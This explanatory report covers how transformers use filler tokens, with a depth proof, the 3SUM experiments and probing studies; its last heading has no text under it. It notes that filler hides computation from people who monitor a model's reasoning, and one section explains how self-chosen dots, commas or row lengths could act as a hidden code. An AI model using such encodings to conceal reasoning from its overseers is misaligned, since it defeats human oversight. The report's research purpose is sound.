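# Why Filler Tokens Add Parallel Width but Not Serial Depth

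## How a transformer computes, and what a filler token is

A filler token is a piece of text without content, such as a dot or the next number in a count, that stands between a question and a language model's answer. A model can still use it, because the network computes something at every piece of text it receives, meaningful or not, and later pieces can draw on those results. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), an early study of step-by-step written reasoning, tested a row of dots to find out whether such reasoning helps because of its content or because it leaves room for more computation before the answer. Filler has since become relevant to oversight too, because people who check a model by reading its reasoning can't tell from a row of dots what the model computed, so they need to know how much it could work out there.

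### Inside a transformer

The language models in this report are transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of text and predict what comes next. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives complete pseudocode for a GPT-style model, including its training and use, in about fifty lines.

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens. "My grandma makes the best apple pie." could be split into 36 characters or 7 words, but in practice designers choose something in between: common words are single tokens, while rarer ones break into segments such as "cious" or "ing". Each place in the sequence is called a position. For every position, the network looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. In the standard description, it then adds a second vector that represents the position. Two dots in a row therefore start with the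 same token vector and differ only in their position vectors.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with its own learned parameters. Write h(i, l) for the vector at position i after l layers. In the compact version that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use for their proofs, which leaves out a normalisation step, one layer does two things:

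- m(i, l) = h(i, l) + attention from position i over h(1, l), …, h(i, l)
- h(i, l + 1) = m(i, l) + feed-forward(m(i, l))

The feed-forward part processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Attention computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it scores every position up to and including i by comparing that position's key with the query at i. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values at those positions. For example, two positions with scores of 2 and 0 would get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Each unit that does this is called an attention head, and real models run several heads in parallel in each layer.

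Every vector on the right-hand side of the first line is an output of layer l, so all positions can go through the next layer at the same time. Each position attends only to itself and the positions to its left.

The vectors h(i, 0), h(i, 1) and so on up to the last layer form the column of activations at position i. Every column in a model has the same height because the designers fix the number of layers when they build it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small network with 4 layers for their experiments in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. Some frontier models have over 100 layers, according to the post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*.

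Since no position attends to later ones, later text cannot change an earlier column. Software therefore keeps the keys and values of every position in memory (the KV cache) and reuses them as the text grows. Later positions can use what was computed at a dot only by attending to that dot's keys and values. There is evidence that these hold useful information. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) copied the stored keys and values of the filler positions from one question into a model's run on another, and the first question's answer moved sharply up the model's ranking of possible answers.

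At the top of each column, a final step called the unembedding turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run of the network from its first layer to its last is called a forward pass. After each pass, a program samples a token from the probabilities at the last position, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick something other than the most probable token. The program appends the sampled token to the text, and the token enters the bottom of the network as a new position with its own column. This process, called token feedback, is the only way a result from the late layers can get back to the early ones in a standard transformer. Li and colleagues describe it as resetting the depth of that result to 0.

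### Three ways of answering

Pfau and colleagues compare three protocols for getting an answer from a model. A question from Brauer and colleagues shows how the protocols differ: "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6, so the answer is 80.

| Format | Text after the question |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Answer: 80 |
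| Filler | . . . . . . . . . . Answer: 80 |
| Chain of thought | Tungsten has atomic number 74. Carbon has atomic number 6. 74 + 6 = 80. Answer: 80 |

In the immediate format, the model must answer straight away. Models tend to explain themselves, so experimenters need a way to prevent this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to give only the number and showed them ten solved problems in that form. He also supplied the word "Answer:", at the start of the model's reply where the system allowed it and at the end of the prompt where it did not. That word and the line breaks around it take up positions but carry no information about the problem, so in practice an immediate answer comes after a handful of empty positions.

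A chain of thought is meaningful intermediate text that the model generates and reads before it answers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) formalizes this as sampling a sequence of steps r₁, …, r_K and then an answer a, given a prompt x. In the example, once the model writes "74", the number becomes an input token that every later position can read from the first layer on. In the filler format, neither 74 nor 6 appears in the text, so if the model computes them, they exist only as activations.

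A token is filler if its identity gives the model no information about the problem or its solution. Greenblatt tried dots, a count from 1 to 300, and a passage of lorem ipsum, all of which qualify. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) were among the first to use the term, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they replaced a model's chain of thought with tokens that each consisted of a space and three periods. Repeating the question is harder to classify. Pfau and colleagues count it as filler because copying the question takes hardly any computation. But a repeated question does carry information about the problem, and it gives the model a second reading in which early words can attend to what came after them the first time. Greenblatt tested repeats separately, which seems safer.

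The number of filler symbols may differ from the number of tokens. Brauer and colleagues count the dots, numbers or letters they append, but in their setup a dot is one token and a "5" is two. A hundred numbers can therefore give a model many more positions than a hundred dots.

Filler must also come after the question to help. A dot at the start of the prompt cannot attend to the question, so nothing computed in its column can depend on the question. A reader pointed this out in the comments on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Brauer and colleagues tried putting filler before the question on their tasks and saw no gain.

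A pause token is a filler token added to the vocabulary specifically to create a delay. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave this token its own embedding and trained models to use it. They preferred a new token to "." or "#" to keep the delay separate from the symbol's usual function. During pretraining, they inserted the token at random positions, up to a tenth of each sequence, and never trained the model to predict it. For a downstream task, they appended a fixed number of pause tokens to the question and ignored the model's output until the last one.

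The pause-token paper describes exactly what the pauses add, and its description also applies to dots. Given K tokens, a transformer computes K vectors in each layer before it produces the next token. Appending M pause tokens raises that to K + M vectors per layer. The only extra parameters are one embedding of 1,024 numbers, in a model with a billion parameters.

Not everyone distinguishes between "filler token" and "pause token". *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses "pause token" for any blank symbol and describes adding such symbols as padding the input, the usual term in complexity theory. The distinction doesn't affect the paper's theorems, but it matters a good deal in experiments, because a model trained to use a pause token may do things with it that a model without that training cannot do with a dot.

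Experiments also differ in who writes the filler. In most of them, including Greenblatt's, the experimenter types it into the prompt, and the network processes the question and all the filler in a single forward pass. In others, the model generates the filler. Wei and colleagues had models print one dot for each character in the equation that the problem called for. Brauer and colleagues showed the open-weights reasoning model Kimi K2.5 a few examples and told it not to reason in words, and it produced its own filler in 71% of attempts.

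For the same text, a transformer computes the same activations whether it generates the dots or receives them in the prompt, because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position. When the model generates the dots, it runs a forward pass for each one and feeds it back in as input, but each dot is known in advance and so carries no information about the problem. But if the model can choose which symbol to print or when to stop, that choice can carry information about the problem, and the symbols are no longer filler in the strict sense.

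### Serial and parallel computation

How much extra positions help a model depends on how much of its task can be done in parallel. Suppose the task is to add eight numbers: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. One person needs seven additions, one after another, but four people can finish in three rounds by adding separate pairs of numbers at the same time. The first round gives 4, 5, 14 and 8, the second gives 9 and 22, and the third gives 31.

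The rule x → x² + 1 (mod 97) squares a number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 3 and applying it eight times gives 10, 4, 17, 96, 2, 5, 26 and 95. Nobody can compute the 96 without first having the 17, or the 17 without the 4, so three more people in the room would not help.

Both tasks take about the same amount of work, with seven additions in one and eight uses of the rule in the other. They differ in serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computations where each needs the result of the one before. The sum has a serial depth of three, and the repeated rule has a serial depth of eight. Parallel width is the number of computations that can run at the same time, which is four in the first round of the sum. London and Kanade similarly write that the depth of a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) corresponds roughly to the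 time it takes when everything that can run in parallel does, and its width to the resources it needs at each level.

The second example is imperfect because there are only 97 possible remainders, so someone could prepare a table of the 97 final answers and look up the right one in a single step. With a modulus hundreds of digits long, the table would be too large to store. Even then, the belief that such a long chain has no shortcut usually rests on conjecture. Li and colleagues compare two similar tasks: addition modulo a small number, which parallelises well, and repeated squaring modulo a prime, which they class as inherently serial under standard hardness assumptions. They acknowledge that their version of repeated squaring does not quite meet the technical conditions of those assumptions.

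In a transformer, the layers correspond to the rounds and the positions to the people in the room. With a chain of thought, the model can write down an intermediate result and process it starting from the first layer. Descriptions of filler are less clear about what it provides. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, says the experiments with dots suggest that the content of reasoning steps may matter less than "the computational time they buy". "Time" here could mean that a row of dots lets a model take more steps, one after another, or only that it lets the model do more at each step. Seven extra people working for an hour add as much working time as one person working seven extra hours, but only the second arrangement gets anyone further along a chain of dependent steps.

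## Why filler positions cannot lengthen a chain of reasoning

Filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A model with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 dependent steps, counting each layer as one step, before it produces the first token of its answer. That limit is the same whether 300 dots follow the question or none do. It follows from four premises about the network and the filler, without any experiment.

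### The premises

1. The model has the same number of layers, L, for every text. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, a single loop runs through the layers from 1 to L. A longer text gives each round of the loop more columns to update, but it doesn't add any rounds.
2. At each layer, attention reads only what the layer below produced, at the same position or an earlier one. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, point out that this is so even when the network has already computed the higher layers at those earlier positions.
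3. Only token feedback takes a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, a restriction that Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) set out to remove in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*.
4. A filler token does not depend on anything the model has computed. Greenblatt's prompts in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* contain the whole count from 1 to N before the model runs, so 57 follows 56 whatever the model has worked out by then.

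The fourth premise is less strict than the definition of filler. A repeated question carries information about the problem, but it cannot depend on the model's intermediate results because the experimenter wrote it in advance. The limit therefore also applies to repeated questions and any other text in the prompt.

### The proof

Write D(i, l) for the longest chain of dependent steps that can lead to h(i, l), the vector at position i after l layers, and count one layer as one step. The network looks up the embedding of a token in the prompt without running any layer, so:

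- D(i, 0) = 0 for every position i

To compute h(i, l), the network needs the vectors that came out of the layer below at positions 1 to i, and nothing else. The longest chain to h(i, l) is therefore one step longer than the longest chain to any of those vectors:

- D(i, l) = 1 + the largest of D(1, l − 1), D(2, l − 1), …, D(i, l − 1)

It follows by induction that D(i, l) = l at every position. At the bottom, D is 0 everywhere. Suppose that after l − 1 layers D equals l − 1 at every position. The largest of several identical numbers is that same number, however many there are, so D(i, l) = 1 + (l − 1) = l. At the top layer, D(i, L) = L.

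Filler only makes the list longer. If a question has 100 tokens, the last position takes the largest of 100 numbers. With 300 dots after the question, it takes the largest of 400. The numbers are all equal, so the extra 300 don't change the result.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds for any transformer of this kind, however large or well trained. It also covers pause tokens, because their embeddings are learned during training but stay the same for every question once training is over.

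A layer is a fairly coarse unit. Each one runs attention and then a feed-forward step, and counting these separately would double every figure in this section. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count individual arithmetic operations instead. By that measure, depth does grow with the length of the text, but only logarithmically, because attention has to add up more terms. Layer count is still a reasonable guide, because in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that it correlates strongly with their own measure of hidden depth across open-weight models, with some exceptions.

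### What changes with a chain of thought

When a model writes a chain of thought, the token at position i + 1 depends on the top of column i. For these tokens, the starting value is no longer 0:

- D(i + 1, 0) = D(i, L)

In a model with L layers, the first generated token starts at depth L and its column ends at depth 2L. Each further token adds another L, so after T tokens the longest possible chain is L × (T + 1) steps. With 80 layers and 300 tokens, that is 80 × 301 = 24,080 steps.

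| Column (80 layers) | Filler: bottom | Filler: top | Chain of thought: bottom | Chain of thought: top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1st token after it | 0 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 2nd token after it | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| 300th token after it | 0 | 80 | 24,000 | 24,080 |

Suppose that each layer of an 80-layer model can apply the rule x → x² + 1 (mod 97) once, and that the model has no lookup table that would let it skip steps. Without extra tokens, it can apply the rule at most 80 times in a row before it answers. Adding 300 dots doesn't raise that limit, though it lets the model apply the rule to many different starting numbers in parallel. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the 80th result, feed it back into the first layer and continue from there.

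*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the network's "effective depth", which exceeds L once outputs loop back to the input. Li and colleagues say that T intermediate steps raise the number of possible serial computations to T. They leave out the factor of L because they treat the number of layers as a constant.

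Both 80 and 24,080 are upper limits, and a real model may fall well short of them. A chain of thought also has to compress its results into a single token at every restart. Tirosh and colleagues note that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so 300 tokens can carry at most about 5,000. The vector at the top of a column consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the model loses whatever does not fit into the token, unless later positions can still pick it up through attention.

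### Long's version of the argument

Brendan Long set out the argument in December 2025, in the post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*. He wrote that an "n-layer network only gets n layers of processing", whatever path the data takes through it. He compared filler to making a model's layers bigger, and chain of thought to adding more layers.

This is a good way to remember the difference, but it isn't exact. Making layers bigger or adding new ones adds weights, whereas filler and chain of thought both reuse the weights the model already has. A new layer also receives the whole vector from the layer below, while each step of a chain of thought passes on a single token. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) has a closer comparison that adds no parameters, in which padding controls the width of the computation and looping (running the text through the same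 layers again) controls its depth.

Long wrote that he had been overestimating what the dots could do, and that Pfau and colleagues had already described this limit in their paper. They call computation "instance-adaptive" when the work at a later token depends on the result at an earlier one, and they class it as incompatible with filler. Sachan's 2023 post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* had explained earlier that extra tokens make the network's computation larger, but the longest path through it is still no longer than the number of layers. London and Kanade say that this limit "should be clear".

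In an earlier forum comment, Long guessed that a model could use roughly as many filler tokens for serial work as it has layers. He reasoned that in a two-layer model, one position could compute something in layer 1 and the next position could build on it in layer 2. He then corrected himself and wrote that filler does not help with sequential reasoning at all. Positions can pass results along this way, but doing so adds no serial depth, because the first position could have built on its own result in layer 2 just as well.

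### Stored results

The cache of keys and values does not remove the limit on serial depth, even though it lets a model read at one dot what it worked out at an earlier one. One forum commenter concluded from this that models can consider a text in greater and greater depth as it grows. The commenter withdrew the claim after someone else went through the loop in Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode and showed that it runs L times however long the text is.

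Later positions do use earlier results stored in the cache, as Brauer and colleagues showed by transplanting keys and values between questions. But the output of layer 10 at one position can only feed into layer 11 or higher at a later one. Each time a result passes to a later position, it also moves up at least one layer, so an 80-layer model allows at most 80 of these steps in sequence.

To answer "when was Obama's wife born?", an example from the replies to Long's post, the model has to identify Michelle Obama before it can look up her date of birth. Suppose it identifies her at layer 60, but the weights holding her date of birth are in layer 30. A later dot can read her name from the cache, but only from layer 61 on, when its own layer 30 has already run. Adding a hundred more dots would not help. If the model wrote "Michelle Obama" as text, the name would enter at the first layer and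 be available by layer 30.

There is some evidence that this happens in real models. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions of this type, in which the model found the intermediate answer too late to reach the final one. Feeding the intermediate result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

Fan and colleagues built a task that raises the same difficulty repeatedly. They trained small transformers to follow programs of 100 simple statements, each of which set a variable, raised or lowered it by one, or did so only if another variable had a certain value. Each time a statement changes a variable, the new value is available only one layer further up, so the model eventually runs out of layers. With three variables, a 4-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy. A version whose attention could read every layer at earlier positions,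 which violates the second premise, reached 99.1%.

This fits the argument, but adding layers had mixed results. Doubling the layers from 4 to 8 raised accuracy to 47.4% with three variables but lowered it from 37.5% to 29.1% with five. If depth were the only obstacle, the deeper model should have done at least as well on both, so some of the failure probably comes from how hard the task is to learn.

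The depth argument can also lead people to the opposite mistake of thinking that filler never helps. Fixed filler tokens cannot store information about the task in progress, but their columns can hold whatever the network computes there. One reader overlooked this in the comments on *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, arguing that filler should never improve an answer because it cannot store such information. Another reader replied that filler gives the model more tokens to compute with during a single forward pass. Long points out that a model can use each dot's position to assign it a different part of the work. Replies to his post add that this extra width can sometimes reduce the number of layers needed for a task that looks serial.

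### Dots that come one after another

Filler looks more like a chain of reasoning when the model generates it. Generating 300 dots and then the first token of the answer takes 301 forward passes, and each pass can start only when the previous one has finished. The computer runs 24,080 layers one after another, as it would for 300 tokens of written reasoning. Sachan describes the possible benefit as more forward passes, or "more time to think".

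Most of the time spent generating the dots adds no depth, because no pass depends on the output of an earlier one. If someone typed the same dots into the prompt, a single pass through 80 layers would do the same computation.

A forum exchange before Long's post addressed this point. One commenter suggested that a model could learn to answer "Yes" after a row of dots in place of writing that 7! contains the factors 3 and 5, which multiply to 15. Another objected that the written version lets the model use its full stack of layers to arrive at "3", then feed "3" into the bottom of the stack for another round. With dots, the model can look for both factors at once, but it cannot feed a result back in to start a second round.

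### When the filler carries information

A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether AIs that output unlimited filler "on their own initiative" might, if capable enough, perform many serial steps. Greater capability alone would not be enough, since the proof holds for any weights. But a model that chooses its own filler can base that choice on what it has computed, in which case the fourth premise fails.

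Suppose the model may print either a dot or a comma at each position. Each position can then carry one bit, and in general a choice among k symbols can carry up to log₂ k bits. Pure filler permits only one symbol, so each position carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With two symbols, the model needs seven positions to write down a remainder modulo 97, since 2⁷ = 128 is the first power of two above 97. A row of 300 dots and commas therefore has room for 42 such remainders.

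Even one bit per token raises the ceiling on depth back to 24,080, because depth measures the length of a chain, not how much information passes along it. A long chain is harder to use, though, with only 300 bits available instead of about 5,000. A random mixture of dots and commas would not help, because the choice of symbol has to depend on the model's intermediate results. The symbols are then a code that only looks like filler. Long mentions that such hidden codes remain possible, at least in theory.

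The length of the row can carry information too. Feng and colleagues describe how a model normally generates text until it produces a token that marks the end, so a model that prints only dots may still control when it stops. If it can stop after any number of dots from 1 to 300, the length can carry up to log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, which is enough for one remainder modulo 97.

The gain in depth is much smaller than with two symbols. As long as the row continues, every new token is a dot, so the column at the 200th dot is the same whatever the model computed at the 199th. The network could therefore compute all 300 columns, and all 300 decisions about whether to stop, in parallel. Only the token that ends the row depends on those decisions. It starts at a depth of 80 and its column ends at 160, so being able to stop adds only one restart. If the model could start a new row after each stop,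 it would get another restart each time, but the token between rows would then be a second symbol, like the comma.

Experimenters can rule out both effects by typing a fixed amount of filler into the prompt, as Greenblatt did. When a model produces its own filler, experimenters need to check that neither the symbols nor their number varies with the intermediate results.

An answer of more than one token can also lengthen the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by giving each output token its own copy of the network, which receives the prompt and the outputs of all the earlier copies. In an 80-layer model, the first token of the answer can draw on at most 80 layers in sequence, the second on up to 160 and the third on up to 240. The limit of 80 is therefore strict only for one-token answers and the first token of longer ones.

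How much the later tokens help depends on the order in which the model must write them. In 667 + 334 = 1001, the leading 1 comes from a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the tens and the hundreds. A model that writes one digit per token from left to right must work out every carry before it writes the first digit, so the restarts from later tokens come too late. If it wrote the digits in reverse order, it could work out one carry per token.

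## What the extra positions add: the 3SUM experiment

In 2023, Lanham et al. and Sachan found that commercial models generally did no better with filler than without it. That left open whether transformers are unable to use filler or just hadn't learned to. Pfau et al. answered this in April 2024 by training small transformers on two artificial problems. The models did far better with filler before the answer than without it. Most later work on filler starts from this result.

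Filler cannot take a transformer beyond TC0, a class of highly parallel problems. Pfau and colleagues therefore chose 3SUM, which is in TC0 but should still be too hard for a model that answers immediately. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* later showed that filler can extend a transformer's reach to all of TC0.

### Three inputs that cancel out

In 3SUM, the model receives a list of inputs, each a short string of digits, and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero. It adds digit by digit and keeps only the last digit of each result, so 7 + 3 counts as 0. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the answer is True if there are three different positions i, j and k such that:

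- xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10) in every digit

An example from the paper has four inputs: A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. One way to solve it is to add every pair and then look for a third input that brings the sum to 00.

| Pair | Sum | Third input needed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | none |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | none |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | none |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | C |
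| C + D | 90 | 10 | B |

The answer is True because B, C and D sum to 0 modulo 10 in both digits: 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. The same triple turns up three times, once for each pair in it.

Triples are hard for a transformer because attention compares two things at a time, a query and a key. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) proved that a single attention head, with feed-forward steps before and after it, can find every input that sums to zero with another input. They also proved that one layer can't do the same for triples unless the number of heads, or the size of the vectors the heads compare, grows polynomially with the number of inputs. One head would be enough if attention scored three positions together, but standard transformers don't do this. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that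 deeper transformers face a similar barrier.

### One dot for each pair

Filler gives the network somewhere to put the pair sums, and once it has those, finding a triple is again a matter of comparing two things: a pair sum and an input. Pfau and colleagues describe how a transformer could do this in three layers:

1. Each dot attends to two inputs and computes their sum.
2. Each dot attends to all the inputs and checks whether one of them completes its sum.
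3. The answer position attends to all the dots and outputs True if any of them found a match.

The model can do the first step, adding two inputs, even though attention computes averages and not sums. The experiment encodes each digit as ten numbers, with a 1 in the slot for that digit and zeros elsewhere. If the dot for B + C puts half its attention on each input, then for the first digit it gets 0.5 in the slot for 1 and 0.5 in the slot for 7. The feed-forward part can learn to turn that combination into an 8.

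A dot's position alone determines which pair it adds. In the example, the first dot could add A and B, the second A and C, and so on in a fixed order. Pfau and colleagues made this easier by including extra information about positions in the inputs. Ordinary language models don't get this information.

None of the six dots depends on a result from another dot, so the model can compute all six sums in the same layer. A longer list requires more dots but still only three layers. With 14 inputs there are 91 pairs, so the model computes 91 sums in the first layer, does 91 searches in the second, and collects the results at the answer position in the third.

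Without filler, the network has only the columns at the inputs and the answer position. With 14 inputs, about 15 columns must compute 91 pairwise sums, an average of roughly six each. The early columns can't compute that many, because an input position can't attend to later ones.

### Results with and without dots

The network was a small version of Meta's Llama language model, with 34 million parameters, 4 layers, 6 attention heads and vectors of 384 numbers. Pfau and colleagues trained it from random weights on 10 million examples. Half of these contained a chain of thought that spelled out the pair sums, and the other half had dots in its place. They tested it on 2,000 new examples with dots only. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to answer immediately, with 25 passes through the data instead of the first network's 5.

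With 6 inputs of three digits each, both networks learned the task. As the list grew longer, the network without filler fell behind. At 12 inputs its accuracy was 66%, which the paper describes as close to random, while the network with filler dots still got every answer right.

Sequences with 12 inputs were already more than 150 tokens long, most of them filler, so a much larger model might need an impractical amount of filler before it saw any benefit. Pfau and colleagues therefore made the inputs harder without adding more of them. With 8 inputs, the gap appeared once each input had at least six digits, and with 10 inputs, three digits were enough. The number of dots depends only on the number of inputs, so the extra digits didn't increase it. Filler can therefore help on fairly short inputs if each part of the problem is hard enough.

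"Let's Think Dot by Dot" also tested whether the dots held useful results. It took a model trained with 184 dots on lists of 14 inputs, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 110 of them (60%). This makes sense, because the model had about two dots for each of the 91 pairs of inputs and needs to add each pair only once.

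A retrained layer might solve part of the problem itself, or might do better simply because it has more positions to read. To rule this out, Pfau and colleagues repeated the test on lists of ten one-digit inputs, which a model can solve without filler. The retrained layer reached 100% accuracy on these lists with only 2% of the dots. The steady rise in accuracy on the harder lists therefore seems to come from what the frozen layers had computed at the dots.

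The network without filler did not learn the task with 12 inputs, even with five times as many passes through the data, but a 4-layer transformer may still be capable of solving it without filler. The paper mentions a rough calculation, based on the work of Sanford and colleagues, which suggests that even a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle up to 10,000 inputs. Pfau and colleagues consider that figure unrealistic because it ignores how hard such a solution is to learn.

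Besides the dots, the two networks differed in their training data. At 12 inputs, half of the filler network's training examples included written-out pair sums, while the comparison network's examples gave only answers. In the tests with more digits, the comparison network was also trained on chains of thought, though of a different kind, and it still did worse.

It is also unclear how much everyday language resembles 3SUM. Sanford and colleagues suspect that problems with a purely three-way structure are rare in practice. For example, a model matching a subject, a verb and an object can probably rely on clues that link them two at a time.

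### When the key comes last

The second problem, 2SUM-Transform, tests another way extra positions can help. When people give a model a long document, they often put the question at the end, where it can't affect the columns for the document.

Plain 2SUM is the task of counting the pairs of inputs that add up to zero, which a transformer can do in a single pass without filler. To make it harder, Pfau and colleagues disguised the inputs by shifting every digit by some amount. They used ten fixed sets of shifts and did not reveal which set applied until the last token of the question.

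Suppose the original inputs include 17 and 93, which cancel out. Shifts of 4 and 5 turn 17 into 52, and shifts of 0 and 8 turn 93 into 91. Since 52 and 91 add up to 43, the network can't recognise the pair without the shifts, which aren't yet available at the input columns. Those columns could cover all ten possibilities in advance, but this would take ten times as many comparisons.

Here the filler repeated the disguised inputs after the key, with a dot after each one. At these new positions the network can attend to both the key and the inputs, so it can undo the shifts there and compare the results. Accuracy was 93.6% with this filler and 78.7% without it. A chain of thought that wrote out the original inputs reached 95.1%, so the filler gave about 90% of the improvement that the chain of thought did. These accuracies are the best of five runs for each format, because the results varied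 a lot between runs. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 63%.

Like a repeated question, this filler lets the network read the input a second time, and the experiment doesn't separate that advantage from the effect of having more positions. The 3SUM experiment separates the two better because its filler was only dots.

### What the models had to see in training

In the main 3SUM experiment, the chains of thought listed the pair sums in a fixed order, and the dots occupied the same positions. The network could therefore learn a method from the chains of thought and also carry it out at the dots. To test how much these examples mattered, Pfau and colleagues trained networks in two ways without such examples.

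First, they trained only on sequences with dots, using lists of 14 inputs with three digits each. Accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as without filler. These networks had as many layers and dots as the successful ones, so they were capable of solving the task, but training did not find a solution.

This is plausible because the examples provide little useful training signal. The correct token after a dot is nearly always another dot, so predicting it doesn't help the network learn which sums to compute. The only useful signal is the single True or False at the end, from which the network would have to learn to divide 91 sums among its dots.

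In the second test, half of the examples had dots and half had an instance-adaptive chain of thought, in which later steps depended on earlier results. Take the inputs A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The chain of thought goes through the triples and checks the second digit only if the first digits cancel out:

- A, B, C: 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, so it goes on to the second digit. There 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, which leaves 2, so the triple fails.
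- A, B, D: 1 + 7 + 1 = 9, so it leaves this triple out.
- A, C, D: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so it leaves this one out as well.
- B, C, D: 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, so the answer is True.

The triples in the chain and their positions depend on the input. The token at a given position has no fixed function, so the chain doesn't show what a dot in that position should compute.

Pfau and colleagues ran this test nine times, with lists of 10, 12 and 14 inputs. In eight runs, networks with dots did no better than networks without filler. The ninth, on lists of 10, scored above 95%, but it still reached 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them.

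We would expect this failure from the depth limit. Writing out the routine lets the model restart from the first layer after each check. A row of dots does not allow this, and four layers leave little room for checks in sequence.

But the test doesn't prove the limit, because 3SUM doesn't need that routine. The three-layer method would have worked here too, and the same kind of network learned to use the dots when the training examples spelled out the pair sums. The networks failed to discover a parallel method from step-by-step examples, but training on dots alone, without those examples, also failed. A training run can fail for many reasons, so the case for the depth limit rests on how a transformer is built.

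There is now some theory on why such methods are hard to learn. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which each input bit is +1 or −1 and the answer is the product of a secret subset of the bits. It builds on an earlier proof that gradient-based training on final answers alone makes almost no progress on this task unless the number of examples or training steps grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Showing the intermediate products during training makes the task learnable.

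Huang and colleagues then remove those products in stages. With 16 secret bits, multiplying in pairs gives 8 products, then 4, then 2, and then the answer. They first train the network with all the products visible, then replace the 8 with blank padding, then the 4, and finally the 2. The error jumps after each replacement but quickly falls again as the network learns to compute the missing products internally. A 4-layer network eventually reached 100% accuracy with only padding between the input and the answer.

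Each level of products takes one layer, so doubling the number of secret bits requires an extra layer, but 3SUM never needs an extra layer. The result also applies to a simplified transformer in which Huang and colleagues fixed in advance which positions each layer updates. An ordinary language model would also have to learn which positions to update at each layer.

Learning to use filler can be difficult for large models as well. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried to train Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, to benefit more from filler. Reinforcement learning made the model strongly prefer certain filler tokens, but neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning produced a benefit that lasted at test time. The model had already gained from filler on some of their tasks before this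 training.

Pfau and colleagues expected language models to start using filler if ordinary text contained enough parallel problems and enough examples of how to solve them in parallel. They especially doubted that it contained enough of these examples, since people tend to write out their reasoning step by step.

### Reading the hidden sums

If the dots hold pair sums, we should be able to find those sums in the network's activations. In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) looked for them in a network of the same size, which he trained on lists of seven inputs with three digits each. He used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the vectors at earlier layers to see which token the network would predict if it stopped there.

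In layers 1 and 2, the top predictions were mostly numbers from the input and from intermediate calculations. Dots began to replace them in layer 3. By layer 4 the top prediction was a dot, but the second was often a number from the hidden chain of thought. This is roughly what we would expect if the network adds pairs in its first layers and then outputs a dot because it was trained to.

Bharadwaj also changed the program to pick its second-choice token whenever the first choice was a dot. This produced a readable chain of thought, and he reports no loss of accuracy on the final answer. That accuracy is limited evidence that the dots held anything useful, because, as he describes the procedure, each number goes back into the network as input. By the end, the network could get the right answer from the written chain of thought alone.

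The set-up raises other doubts. Pfau and colleagues' networks could solve lists of six three-digit inputs without filler, so lists of seven may hardly require it. Bharadwaj also says his training data mixed filler with step-dependent chains of thought, the combination that failed to transfer in eight of nine runs. He doesn't report how often a decoded number was the correct sum for its pair.

Even a correct sum might not affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues later used their transplants to test for this in much larger models.

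## What complexity theory proves about filler and chain of thought

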